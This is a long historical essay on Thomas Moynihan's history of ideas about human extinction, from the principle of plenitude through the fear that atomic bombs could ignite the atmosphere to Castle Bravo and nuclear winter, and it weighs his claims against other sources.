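# Thomas Moynihan on the Nuclear Age and the Origins of Existential Risk Studies

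## Moynihan's history of human extinction before the bomb

Existential risk studies is a research field that took shape around 2000. Its researchers define, estimate and try to reduce risks that would end humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and asteroid strikes. Nuclear weapons are prominent in the field's history, but Thomas Moynihan, a British historian of ideas, thinks the idea that humanity might die out is older than the bomb. On his account, European thinkers arrived at it in the eighteenth century, and nuclear weapons later turned it from a speculation into a matter of policy.

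Moynihan took up the subject in about 2012 and wrote his doctoral thesis on it at Oriel College, Oxford, *The intellectual discovery of human extinction* (2019). He followed it with an article in the journal *Futures*, *Existential risk and human extinction* (2020), and a book for general readers, *X-Risk* (2020). Around then he worked with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed at Oxford. He later moved to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ (2025) introduced him as a visiting researcher there. CSER's page *Thomas Moynihan* now lists him as a research affiliate and describes his current project as a book on how people slowly realised that present actions and accidents can scar the whole future of life on Earth. He had earlier planned a history of longtermism, the view that the far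 future deserves much more moral weight than it usually gets. The current book seems related to that plan but may be separate.

Moynihan works inside the field whose history he writes. *Elites Against Extinction*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, disparagingly calls him FHI's "informal in-house historian". He is open about his purpose, and told the Anti-Apocalyptus newsletter that history is "the forging of an active argument for actions in the present" and that a long pedigree helps to show that worry about extinction is not a passing fad. He therefore has a stake in finding a long pedigree, though this doesn't make his dates wrong.

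Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper. New Space Economy (2026) quotes his definition of it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, defines it more simply in his book *The Precipice* (2020) as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. expanding.mind's *The Precipice*, an outline of the book, lists three ways this could happen: extinction, a collapse with no recovery, and a dystopia that nobody can escape. Both definitions cover more than extinction, since a permanent worldwide tyranny could qualify with billions of people still alive. Moynihan's thesis treats "existential risk" and "risk of human extinction" as near synonyms, but the history he tells is mostly about extinction.

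### Apocalypse and extinction

Moynihan supposes that people have foretold the end of the world for as long as they have told stories. His case that human extinction is a modern idea therefore depends on showing that the old prophecies were about something else.

Moynihan distinguishes apocalypse, which gives people "a sense of an ending", from extinction, which is "the ending of sense". In an apocalypse, as he uses the word, the end of the world reveals and completes a moral order. God separates the good souls from the bad, and justice is done. In his timeline *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020), Moynihan adds that in the old mythologies meaning always survives somewhere, whether in an afterlife, in humanlike gods, or in a creation that begins again. In extinction, the species ends for good, nobody learns anything from its end, and the physical universe continues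 without it.

Moynihan calls the ideas of Judgement Day and human extinction "false friends", a linguistic term for pairs like the English word "gift" and the German *Gift*, which means poison. Confusing the two has practical consequences, because there is no point in trying to prevent Judgement Day, or in checking a forecast of it, if it will come whatever anyone does. Extinction has causes, so people can estimate its likelihood and perhaps avert it.

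Around 1800, Romantic poets liked to picture later travellers among the remains of London or Paris. In an interview for the FUTURES Podcast, *Humanity's Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*, Moynihan points out that these scenes do not depict extinction, because the ruins still have a visitor and history continues for someone. Most disaster films also keep a survivor or an alien onlooker, since a story with nobody left in it is hard to tell. Moynihan considers Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), in which a plague kills humanity, the first proper depiction of the modern idea of human extinction, because the plants and animals carry on afterwards.

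When the newsletter asked Moynihan how religious apocalypse relates to present-day ideas of existential risk, he answered, "To be blunt, none." He was more careful in a long podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, where he allowed that some traditions outside Christianity contain some of the ingredients of extinction, though never all of them together. The more careful position is easier to defend. Even if religious apocalypse and existential risk differ in content, people may have carried habits of feeling from one to the other.

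In the same interview, Moynihan took back part of *X-Risk*. After saying that everything is at stake in extinction, he remarked that he had "imbued too much unique significance on humanity" in the book. He now describes the loss as the end of any effort to make the world better, for animals and other sentient beings as well as for people. This changes his view of what extinction would destroy, but not his account of when people discovered the possibility.

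### The principle of plenitude

Religion alone cannot explain why the idea came so late, because there were ancient materialists who did not have it either. Moynihan's explanation is an assumption about possibility, which historians of philosophy call the principle of plenitude. He told 80,000 Hours that it comes in three strengths:

- whatever can happen will happen;
- whatever can happen will happen reliably, again and again;
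- everything that can happen is happening now, and always will be.

All three rest on an older meaning of the word "possible", under which a thing is possible only if it occurs at some time. Philosophers today usually call a thing possible if its description contains no contradiction, even if it never occurs. Moynihan finds Aristotle reasoning in the older way about species. On this argument, past time is infinite, so every real possibility has already occurred. If species could vanish and never return, they would have done so by now. The world is still full of species, so they cannot vanish for good.

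The weakest form of the principle, "whatever can happen will happen," does not rule out extinction. Humanity has to exist only once to satisfy it, and if permanent extinction is possible, the principle implies that it will happen. Moynihan's argument needs the middle form, on which humanity's existence now guarantees that it will exist again. Most of his examples include this idea of return, so the gap does not defeat his argument, but a writer who held only the weakest form could consistently have believed in extinction.

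Moynihan's best ancient example is Lucretius, the Roman poet and materialist. Lucretius sounds modern when he writes that the world is ageing and will fall apart, but he also wrote that "you can have no final instance of a dying kind" and that other worlds have peoples of their own. Christian writers added that God made the world as good as it could be, so any loss of value in one place must be made up elsewhere. Moynihan first called this outlook "indestructible value", but has since tried "invariable value", after Ord pointed out to him that it ruled out lasting gains as much as lasting losses.

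The astronomy of Copernicus and Galileo at first widened the scope of the principle of plenitude, although it might have been expected to discredit it. Astronomers reasoned that any planets around other stars would be a waste of space without inhabitants, so they supposed that people lived there. In an article for The Conversation (2019), Moynihan quotes a British astronomer who wrote in 1750 that the destruction of the Earth would matter as little to the cosmos as "Birth-Days or Mortalities" do on Earth.

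The same article has the clearest example of how the assumption worked. In the 1760s someone at a dinner party asked Denis Diderot, the French philosopher and editor of the *Encyclopédie*, whether humans would go extinct. Diderot said yes, but added that after some millions of years the "biped animal who carries the name man" would evolve again. He accepted that every living human would die, but not that the loss would be final, because nature had produced humans once, could still do so, and had unlimited time. Anyone who reasons like this can discuss human extinction and see no reason to prevent it.

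In the 1770s Baron d'Holbach, a French contemporary of Diderot, mocked the belief that other planets hold beings like us, and wrote that if the Earth perished, our species would disappear irreversibly with it. This is extinction in Moynihan's sense. Diderot's version differs only in that humanity returns.

Émile Torres, who has written a rival history of the subject, agrees with Moynihan about the older belief. Torres (2026) writes in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* that for nearly all of Western history virtually everyone thought humanity indestructible, including those who granted that it could go extinct. Moynihan acknowledges that the record is thin. Most human thoughts left no trace, so he does not expect to find the true first instance of an idea. Asked what would refute him, he said it would take a writer from 300 BC with as much insight into humanity's future as Ord. As he conceded,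 this is a very demanding standard. One clear ancient statement of permanent extinction, however crude, would damage his stronger claim that the idea was *unthinkable* before a certain date.

Several developments weakened the belief in plenitude. Late medieval theologians, who disliked the idea that God had no choice about what to create, had already worked out the newer meaning of "possible" as free from contradiction. Fossils later provided evidence of extinction. A fossil shell might belong to a species still alive on the sea floor, but a living mastodon would be harder to overlook. Thomas Jefferson expected to find mammoths in the American interior until the 1790s, by which time most naturalists had accepted that such animals were extinct. By 1800 the French anatomist Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species. Geologists also found deep rocks without fossils, which suggested that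 the Earth had once been lifeless. If life was not permanent here, there was little reason to assume it existed everywhere else. Probability theory gave people a way to reason about disasters that nobody had witnessed. In 1773, for example, the astronomer Joseph Lalande calculated the chance that a comet would hit the Earth.

Moynihan gives equal weight to a change in philosophy. An empty planet is a "waste" only to someone who values what might have lived there, and Enlightenment writers, Kant above all, warned against reading such judgements into nature. Once people stopped assuming that the universe would preserve what they valued, they could see protecting it as their own responsibility.

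### Four phases

Moynihan's timeline divides this history into four phases.

| Phase | Dates | What people assumed | An example from the timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indestructible value | Prehistory to 1600 | Whatever perishes will return | Plato's cataclysms wipe out earlier humanities, within an eternal cycle |
| Cosmic nonchalance | 1600 to 1800 | Worlds can end, but humanlike beings live elsewhere or will evolve again | In 1796 Laplace warns that the risk from comets adds up over time, but expects civilisation to re-emerge |
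| Cosmic loneliness | 1800 to 1950 | Much of the universe may be empty; extinction is plausible and final, but remote | Mary Shelley publishes *The Last Man* in 1826 |
| Astronomical value | About 1950 to the present | Extinction is a pressing danger, and a great deal depends on avoiding it | Bostrom introduces the term "existential risk" in 2002 |

During the third phase, geologists largely adopted uniformitarianism, the view that only slow processes seen today may explain the past. It prevailed from the 1830s, and Moynihan thinks it held back the study of sudden catastrophes for more than a century. Early evolutionary theory was also reassuring. Many Victorians expected a species as successful as ours to give way to better descendants, and they worried more about degeneration than extinction.

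Moynihan dates the start of the fourth phase to about 1950, although its first entries are for 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller feared that a fission bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and 1945, the year of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He writes that nuclear weapons "for the first time, make extinction a policy issue". Human-made dangers become the main concern in this phase, and around 2000 researchers develop a rigorous way of analysing them.

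The fourth phase takes its name from "astronomical value", the idea that, in a universe that looks sterile, a humanity that survived and spread could greatly increase the amount of value there is. The evidence for that sterility came from outside weapons research. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi, who had helped build the bomb, asked why there was no sign of extraterrestrials, and from the 1960s radio searches found none. In 1964 the biologist George Gaylord Simpson argued that evolution elsewhere need not lead to anything like us. Moynihan does connect the bomb to this view of the universe, since after the bomb technological intelligence began to look like a fluke that might destroy itself. But even in his account, the bomb explains the phase's urgency better than its scale of values.

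### Natural and self-caused extinction

Moynihan told the FUTURES Podcast that people began to worry about extinction by natural disaster in about 1750, and about causing their own extinction in about 1900. The later worry grew faster after the First World War and spread much further after the Second.

Moynihan identifies a few forerunners, of whom the most striking is Vladimir Odoevsky, a Russian prince and writer of futuristic fiction. In 1844, reacting to Thomas Malthus's theory that population outruns food, Odoevsky imagined a crowded humanity that uses up its resources, sees its civilisation collapse, and then kills itself off in an explosion. Moynihan counts this as the first speculation on omnicide, the killing of all human beings by human action. The Marquis de Sade had advocated voluntary extinction in 1796, but Odoevsky was describing a danger. Odoevsky also imagined humanity escaping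 extinction by expanding its economy beyond the Earth and building huge machines to push comets away.

Few people followed him for half a century. After 1918 the idea reached a wider audience, including Winston Churchill, and people named engineered disease and mechanised war as possible causes of human extinction.

By 1945, people had been discussing natural extinction for nearly two centuries and self-caused extinction for several decades, so the nuclear age did not create the idea. But people had accepted it less uniformly than the phases suggest. In his entry for 1918, Moynihan writes that confidence in humanlike beings evolving again "remains high", and he traces that belief from Diderot as far as the twentieth-century astronomer Edwin Hubble. Many educated people probably still held a view like Diderot's on the eve of the bomb. Those who did fear that humanity might wipe itself out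 had reason to treat the danger as distant because, as Moynihan told the Anti-Apocalyptus newsletter, no technology yet existed that could do it.

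## The fear that splitting atoms would burn the Earth, 1903 to 1946

Four decades before the atomic bomb, a few scientists suggested that someone splitting atoms in a laboratory might start a chain reaction that would consume the Earth. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, later worried about atmospheric ignition, in which a nuclear explosion would set the whole air or sea burning. In his BBC Future article *The fear of a nuclear fire that would consume Earth* (2023), Moynihan traces the idea from 1903 to 1946 and considers how much the earlier speculation influenced the later physicists.

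### Soddy's storehouse

Until about 1900, nearly everyone thought atoms were indestructible. Research on radioactivity, above all Marie Curie's, then showed that some atoms break down and release energy. According to Sclove (1989), in *From Alchemy to Atomic War*, Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that this was a million times the energy released by the same weight of any known explosive. By the spring of 1903, Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy, who had worked together on radioactivity in Montreal, were convinced that ordinary elements probably hold similar amounts of energy.

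Early in 1903, Soddy ended an essay by suggesting that the planet was a "storehouse" of explosive and that some tinkering scientist might find a "suitable detonator". Astronomers had long speculated that the asteroid belt was the wreck of an exploded planet, but they knew of no force that could have destroyed it. Soddy thought radioactivity might be such a force. Rutherford reportedly joked soon afterwards that a "fool" in a laboratory might "blow up the universe unawares", and by the end of the year newspapers were writing about a key that could blow up the Earth at a touch.

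Moynihan reads all this as showmanship. He thinks the two men wanted to frighten people into paying attention to a science that was barely a year old. Sclove gives some support for this. Soddy began a second career as a populariser in 1903, at 25, and he wrote one article that July partly to encourage an English radium industry that would supply researchers.

But Moynihan goes too far when he writes that Soddy had "not a shred of serious insight". Measurements supported Soddy's claim that atoms store enormous energy. He was guessing only when he suggested that something might set it off, and in 1908 he admitted that nobody had any hint of how to begin looking for a way to release it. He also kept discussing the subject long after radioactivity had become famous, telling public audiences in 1915 that atomic energy was more likely to bring mass annihilation in war than to end fuel shortages.

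Meanwhile, other people took up the idea. In 1909 the Irish geologist John Joly suggested that atomic explosions might explain "new stars", which suddenly flare up in the night sky. Some wondered if these were planets whose inhabitants had set off such an explosion by accident in a laboratory. In 1921 the German chemist Walther Nernst compared humanity to creatures living on a ball of gunpowder, who would vanish as soon as someone handed them a torch.

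Three years later T. F. Wall, an engineer at Sheffield University, announced that he would soon try to split copper atoms, and local journalists reported that he might "evaporate" the city and the universe with it. The *Otago Daily Times* article *The Mighty Atom* (1924) printed some of the letters he received. One writer begged him to leave things alone and signed as "One Who is Frightened". Another asked him to postpone the end of the world until the staff had had their half-holiday and drawn their September salaries. The newspaper attributed the alarm to scientists, who for years had described such experiments as full of unknown possibilities. Moynihan's explanation is much the same.

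### The Manhattan Project's calculation

Edward Teller raised the danger at a meeting of physicists in Berkeley in 1942. His version involved fusion, in which light nuclei join together and release energy. A fission bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and the heat from that might fuse the surrounding nitrogen too, spreading the reaction around the world.

*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, then estimated that the probability was very low, and that Robert Oppenheimer took a train to consult Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. Compton later recalled agreeing with him that they needed further experiments to be sure. A 1959 magazine article gives a more dramatic version, in which Compton would let the project proceed only if the chance of vaporising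 the world was below three in a million. Nautilus calls the reality "more mundane" and suggests that Oppenheimer lost his fear quickly.

Still, at Trinity, the first test, in July 1945, people joked that the atmosphere might catch fire. Minutes later, the flash lasted much longer than James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, had expected, and for an instant he believed that it had happened.

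The worry became more public in 1946, when the United States prepared to explode bombs at Bikini Atoll, one of them under water. The physicist Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate, wrote to Bethe that he found the case for running even the slightest risk "exceedingly weak". Moynihan cites a piece in *Science* that June reporting that not only "non-scientists" were "disturbed over the prospect". Bethe had already replied to such fears in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March by comparing the bomb with the inside of a star. Even at 20 million degrees, he wrote, a star takes several billion years to use up its hydrogen, which is at least 10¹⁷ times slower than an explosion.

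Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the fuller argument in a secret Los Alamos report of August 1946. The report compares how fast fusion would add energy to the hot air at every temperature with how fast the air would lose it. It isn't clear whether the physicists had relied on exactly this reasoning before Trinity.

On the side of the gains, the report concentrates on nitrogen, which makes up most of the air and fuses more readily than oxygen. The most dangerous reaction that the three physicists thought plausible joins two nitrogen nuclei and produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle, which is a helium nucleus:

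¹⁴N + ¹⁴N → ²⁴Mg + ⁴He + 17.7 MeV

Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse when they meet, so the three physicists exaggerated on purpose. They assumed that any two nuclei that touch will fuse, and that every fusion releases the full 17.7 MeV (million electronvolts, a unit of energy suited to single nuclei).

The losses come mainly from electrons. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons around them, and the electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away without heating any more nitrogen. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

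safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

The air can ignite only if the ratio of energy lost to energy gained falls below one. At lower temperatures, the losses are thousands of times larger than the gains. The ratio shrinks as the air gets hotter, but the lowest calculated value was about 1.6, at a temperature of around 10 MeV.

A margin of 1.6 is small, but it applies at 10 MeV, which corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees, and a bomb heats the air to only a few million. The hot region would also have to be very large. Alpha particles travel about 57 metres through air before they lose their energy, so they would escape from a much smaller fireball and the reaction would stop. To heat enough air, the bomb itself would need a volume of more than 1000 cubic metres, the size of a cube ten metres on each side. In a fireball that big, X-rays would also collide with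 electrons and take more energy from them, which would raise the safety factor further.

The three physicists concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, but they could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning". Because their argument was complex and had little experimental support, they called further work "highly desirable".

In his timeline, Moynihan writes that bomb development went ahead "even though scientists later concluded more research was needed" to be certain. This fairly describes the report's last paragraph but omits the main finding, so a reader could easily conclude that the physicists had no good answer. His BBC article is better on this point, because he says there that they judged the disaster "unlikely".

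Wiescher and Langanke recount that further work followed in the 1950s, when physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured nitrogen fusion with a purpose-built accelerator and found it less probable than the 1946 report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told them directly why the measurements mattered. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory ruled out ignition of the air or the oceans under any circumstances. The oceans would ignite only if they had twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do and a bomb of 20 million megatons set them off.

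### Whether the physicists inherited the fear

Moynihan argues that earlier speculation by Soddy and Rutherford plausibly influenced Teller's worry. If Soddy had left out his remark, or Rutherford had not repeated the idea, it might never have gained enough momentum to attract Oppenheimer's attention. Moynihan allows that the physicists might have arrived at the fear anyway.

Wells dedicated *The World Set Free*, his 1914 novel about atomic war, to Soddy's book *The Interpretation of Radium* and acknowledged that the novel owed "long passages" to one chapter. The older imagery also appears in the wartime programmes. The Manhattan Project's official history mentions exploding stars when discussing ignition and predicts that understanding them better will help answer the question, which is close to Joly's suggestion of 1909. In Germany, according to a passage from Albert Speer's memoirs in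 Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Werner Heisenberg would not say for certain that a chain reaction could be kept under control, and Hitler disliked the prospect of ruling over "a glowing star". The German worry was that fission would not stop, so it resembles Soddy's picture more than Teller's.

For Teller, there is a more direct explanation. Wiescher and Langanke point out that he spent part of the 1930s studying how stars produce their energy. In 1938 he and George Gamow worked out how to calculate the rate of fusion in a hot gas, and the 1946 report uses the same method. Teller was also an early and tireless advocate of a fusion bomb, in which a fission explosion would ignite deuterium. Anyone working on that problem would eventually ask what else the explosion might ignite, and Wiescher and Langanke think these deliberations triggered the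 fear about nitrogen.

Soddy had offered no mechanism, and Teller's came from astrophysics that did not exist in 1903. On present evidence, Teller could probably have reached the idea without Soddy. The inherited story seems to better explain why the idea stuck with other people, such as the newspaper readers of 1924 and perhaps the men joking at Trinity.

A letter or notebook from 1942 in which one of the Berkeley group mentioned the old stories would support Moynihan's argument, while notes showing that Teller got the idea of the air igniting directly from his deuterium calculations would weaken it. It would also help to know whether physicists who had never heard the stories, perhaps in the Soviet or Japanese programmes, had the same worry once they began to think about fusion.

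Moynihan has since found material that makes Soddy look less important. His second article on fears of this kind, *“Mirror life” and the recurring nightmare of scientific apocalypse* (Big Think, 2025), cites the English economist W. S. Jevons. In 1874 Jevons imagined creatures living happily in an atmosphere of inflammable gas, unaware of what a "single spark" would do, and asked how we know that we are not in their position. The article also cites a Hungarian science writer's report that when the first electric arc furnaces appeared in the 1890s, no one was sure that they wouldn't ignite the air. The Hungarian was writing some decades later and may have read atomic fears back into the 1890s. But Jevons's date is secure, which makes it harder to believe that the theme depended on one remark in 1903.

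### Moynihan's lessons

Moynihan draws two lessons from the story. The first is that people partly inherit their fears by accident, because a theme can take hold through familiarity long before anyone has done serious research on it. The second is that speculation can become real very quickly. In 1929, sixteen years before Hiroshima, the Nobel-winning physicist Robert Millikan wrote that the energy from cracking atoms might keep "the corner peanut or popcorn man going" but would do no more than that.

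The two lessons, however, are about different predictions. The inherited fear was of a fire that would consume the planet, which turned out to be physically impossible. Soddy had predicted the atomic weapon on better grounds, and it became real. Millikan's mistake is a good reason not to dismiss a technology because nobody can build it yet, but it doesn't show that people should have given the planetary fire more credence.

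Moynihan warns that comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons can be overstretched, then applies both lessons to AI. He thinks the more outlandish-sounding scenarios of AI doom deserve "thoughtful scrutiny", not "hasty dismissal". This is reasonable, but where a fear came from is weak evidence of whether it is correct. The Manhattan Project's physicists could settle theirs by calculating a ratio, whereas AI has no agreed calculation of that kind.

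His Big Think article leans further towards precaution. Mirror life would be organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned that such organisms might evade immune defences and spread through ecosystems. (Moynihan says the warning appeared in *Nature*, but McCarty and Moorhouse, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, say it was *Science*.) He admits that scientists have raised similar alarms before without disaster following, for instance over black holes from particle colliders, but denies that this is a reason to relax, since Jevons's creatures had also been lucky until the spark. But this argument applies to any new experiment, so it can justify checking for a danger but cannot show how large the danger is.

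Mirror life also compares awkwardly with Soddy's storehouse. The scientists who warned about it supported their warning with a technical report of about 300 pages, though they judged mirror bacteria to be "at least a decade away", according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reported that by April 2025, 96 experts had endorsed a call for governance to prevent it, and the public had hardly noticed. Experts became worried about something with very little hold on the popular imagination, which suggests that they don't always need a familiar story to direct their attention.

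Moynihan ends his BBC article with fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion spreads. He writes that visions of a burning planet caught on easily, but "no-one clearly anticipated" this more ordinary danger, which still harms communities today. He concludes that people should attend to both the dramatic and the tangible risks of AI, without letting either distract from the other.

The remark about fallout seems right for Soddy's generation but is wrong about the people who worked on the bomb. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls warned the British government in a memorandum that the wind would spread radioactive material from an atomic bomb, killing civilians. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller noted in 1946 that even a nitrogen reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might catastrophically contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. In a Los Alamos report the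 following March, *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, Reines (1947) estimated how many bombs it would take to pollute the air. All three documents were secret, and most of the public didn't learn how far fallout could travel until 1954.

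## Hiroshima, the hydrogen bomb and nuclear winter as threats of extinction

Moynihan writes that nuclear weapons first made extinction a policy issue, but he doesn't say which policies he means or exactly when this happened. The change may have come later than Hiroshima, because few people seem to have feared for the whole species until 1954, when they learned how far fallout could travel.

In his entry for 1945, Moynihan writes that faith in inevitable progress took "a battering" and that technological intelligence began to look rare and perhaps "maladaptive", meaning harmful to the species that has it. This would have weakened Diderot's reassurance, because the prospect of intelligent beings evolving again is less comforting if they tend to destroy themselves. But the entry names nobody who reasoned this way in 1945, so the claim is hard to check.

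In 1950, the physicist Leo Szilard suggested that a "planet-killing" cobalt bomb was feasible. It would be a hydrogen bomb surrounded with cobalt, which the explosion would turn into a radioactive form. This form takes years to decay, so winds would have time to carry it around the world. Nobody had yet tested a hydrogen bomb, but Szilard was clearly describing a weapon that could kill everyone.

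### Castle Bravo

In *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands*, Torres (2023) argues that the turning point was 1 March 1954, when the United States carried out Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll. Apocalyptic language was already common in 1945, and newsreels reported that eyewitnesses had called Hiroshima "Doomsday itself". But in Torres's view, almost nobody meant that humanity might die out, and people thought of atomic bombs as much more powerful weapons for states to use against each other.

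The philosopher Bertrand Russell is Torres's best example. In an article he began between the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Russell wrote that mankind must acquire some common sense or "we shall all perish". But people survive in the worst case he describes, living in small farming communities, as in the Dark Ages, after the large cities are gone. An army lieutenant made a similar prediction in 1946, telling an Ohio newspaper that people would fight "the war after the next war" with spears.

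Castle Bravo's designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT, but got about 15, roughly a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The explosion threw some ten million tons of pulverised coral, coated with radioactive material, into the air. The coral fell as white flakes over about 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and onto the deck of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. By evening the crew had begun to show signs of radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, later died.

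Scientists then detected traces of the fallout in Japan, Australia, India, the United States and parts of Europe. For the question of extinction, this mattered more than the size of the blast, because fallout might reach people who live too far away for any bomb's blast to harm them. The US Civil Defense Administration wrote in 1955 that fallout had been "of little concern" to it before the facts of the 1954 explosion came out. Until then, people who lived a few miles from a likely target could assume they were safe, but the tests had shown that deadly fallout could travel nearly 200 miles.

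Russell changed his mind within months. In a book published later in 1954 he wrote of "the extermination of mankind". Two days before Christmas he told a BBC radio audience of six or seven million that, according to the best authorities, a war with hydrogen bombs was "quite likely to put an end to the human race". He gave the Bikini test as a reason. The following year he and Albert Einstein repeated the warning of "universal death" in a joint manifesto, which hundreds of newspapers carried.

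In 1956 the German Jewish philosopher Günther Anders divided history into three periods. In the first, all human beings were mortal. In the second, which began with the Holocaust, all human beings were killable. In the third, which began with thermonuclear weapons, humankind as a whole was killable. Three years later the theatre critic Kenneth Tynan wrote in *The New Yorker* that people were equipped for a new crime and that "a good name for it would be omnicide". The philosopher John Somerville popularised the word in the 1980s. Moynihan finds the idea in Odoevsky's fiction of 1844, but apparently few people had needed a word for it before the hydrogen bomb.

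Russell's writings are good evidence because they address the same subject nine years apart. Torres claims more broadly that references to human extinction were very rare before the test and "pretty much everywhere" immediately afterwards. Torres bases this on archival reading and gives no count. A search of newspapers and parliamentary debates from 1945 to 1960 could test the claim fairly easily.

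### 1945 or 1954

Torres's essay doesn't mention Moynihan. It disputes the common assumption, which Torres once shared, that people recognised the danger of extinction as soon as the atomic age began. Moynihan doesn't claim this in his 1945 entry, and he dates his fourth phase from about 1950, so the two accounts are mostly compatible. Hiroshima could have shaken people's faith in progress without making them fear extinction, and Castle Bravo could then have shown them how a war might kill everyone.

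The remaining difference between Moynihan and Torres is largely one of emphasis. Moynihan treats nuclear weapons as a single cause, and his timeline leaves out both Castle Bravo and Russell's broadcast. Torres makes a good case that the public reacted very differently to atomic bombs and hydrogen bombs.

Torres overstates the case by writing that before the hydrogen bomb "no one worried that humanity itself could be extinguished by splitting the atom". The fear in 1946 that the Bikini tests might ignite the air or the sea is only a partial exception, because it concerned a test accident rather than a war. Szilard's cobalt bomb is a better exception, because it was a weapon and he described it four years before Castle Bravo. Some weapons scientists had also secretly considered worldwide contamination. Torres's date best marks when the fear of extinction through war became common among the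 public.

Anders thought thermonuclear weapons had made humankind killable, but he also proposed a new calendar with 1945 as year zero, and in 1958 wrote that "we live in the Year 13 of the Calamity". Once people feared the hydrogen bomb, they could look back on Hiroshima as the beginning of the danger. This may be why so many now assume that the fear of extinction also began with Hiroshima.

It is also unclear how far extinction became an issue for *policy*. The 1955 civil defence document shows officials responding to fallout, but they were concerned with people a couple of hundred miles from an explosion, not with the survival of the species. Russell and Einstein did urge governments to change course because of the risk of extinction. Moynihan's claim is easy to defend if he means that humanity's survival now seemed to depend on governments' decisions about their weapons. If he means that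 governments planned around the risk of extinction, he would need evidence from their records.

### From the dinosaurs to nuclear winter

According to Torres, fear of extinction receded somewhat in the 1960s and peaked again in the 1980s. This later peak was partly due to nuclear winter, a newly discovered way a war could harm people far from any explosion. Research on nuclear winter owed a good deal to work on the dinosaurs.

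In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two colleagues reported finding a thin layer of rock, rich in iridium, that dated from when the dinosaurs disappeared. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids, so they concluded that a huge asteroid had hit the Earth. Dust from the impact would have darkened the sky and stopped plants from growing. In Rorotoko's *Catastrophic Thinking* (2020), the historian David Sepkoski quotes Luis Alvarez's estimate that the impact was as destructive as "100,000,000 hydrogen bombs".

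The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, one of the researchers who first worked out nuclear winter, recalls in the Future of Life Institute's *Brian Toon on Nuclear Winter* that most of them came to the problem "by way of the extinction of the dinosaurs". They had studied pollution from supersonic aircraft and the effect of volcanic clouds on the climate before working on the asteroid impact. They already had most of the tools they needed, because studying dust from an impact, ash from a volcano or smoke from a burning city involves similar questions about how much sunlight gets through and for how long.

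In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war could start enormous forest fires and fill the lower atmosphere with dark smoke. They didn't say whether the smoke would cool or warm the ground, as Alan Robock, another leading researcher on nuclear winter, and his colleagues explain in a history of the theory. The following year Richard Turco, Toon and others realised that burning cities and industrial areas would produce even more smoke than forests, and that soot from them would rise much higher. Their argument has four steps:

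1. Nuclear explosions set fire to cities, which contain large amounts of fuel.
2. The fires produce soot, and some of it reaches the stratosphere, above the clouds, where rain cannot wash it out.
3. Winds spread the soot around the world. It absorbs sunlight, so the ground below becomes colder and darker.
4. Crops fail, perhaps for several years, and people starve in countries that no bomb has hit.

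Fallout had already made distance from the targets less of a protection, but people could shelter from it while the radioactivity declined. Shelters would help less against a famine lasting years. Sepkoski writes that the researchers predicted extinctions on a scale not seen for 65 million years, "potentially including the human species". He thinks films such as *The Day After* (1983) did much to alarm the public, but it was the idea of nuclear winter that convinced people a nuclear war would end civilisation.

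### Moynihan on Alvarez and Byron

Moynihan says the Alvarez finding caused a kind of revolution in the earth sciences, after which researchers could take unprecedented disasters seriously. Before that, under uniformitarianism, scientists who brought up sudden catastrophes could expect their colleagues to laugh at them, he told 80,000 Hours. Charles Darwin had expected species to die out mostly because better-adapted ones replaced them. Well into the twentieth century, even some palaeontologists wrote about the dinosaurs as if they had deserved their fate. The evidence of an asteroid impact suggested that a successful species could die out through bad luck.

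Other sources broadly support this account. *Crater, Catastrophe, Contingency*, an essay on Walter Alvarez's books, describes uniformitarianism as "deeply embedded" through most of the twentieth century. But the revolution was slower than Moynihan's phrase suggests. In his own timeline, scientists were asking in about 1950 whether exploding stars had caused past extinctions. Geologists did not confirm the crater, which lies under nearly a mile of sediment in and around Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula, until 1991. The nuclear winter researchers were therefore using the asteroid theory years before geologists had the strongest evidence for it.

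Their debt to that theory would fit Moynihan's history well, since a change in geology helped scientists notice a danger from weapons that had existed for decades. Yet he writes very little about nuclear winter. His timeline has an entry for the Alvarez finding and mentions the hole in the ozone layer, but it has no entry for nuclear winter. From the Alvarez finding, he draws only the lesson that astronomical disasters can threaten life on Earth.

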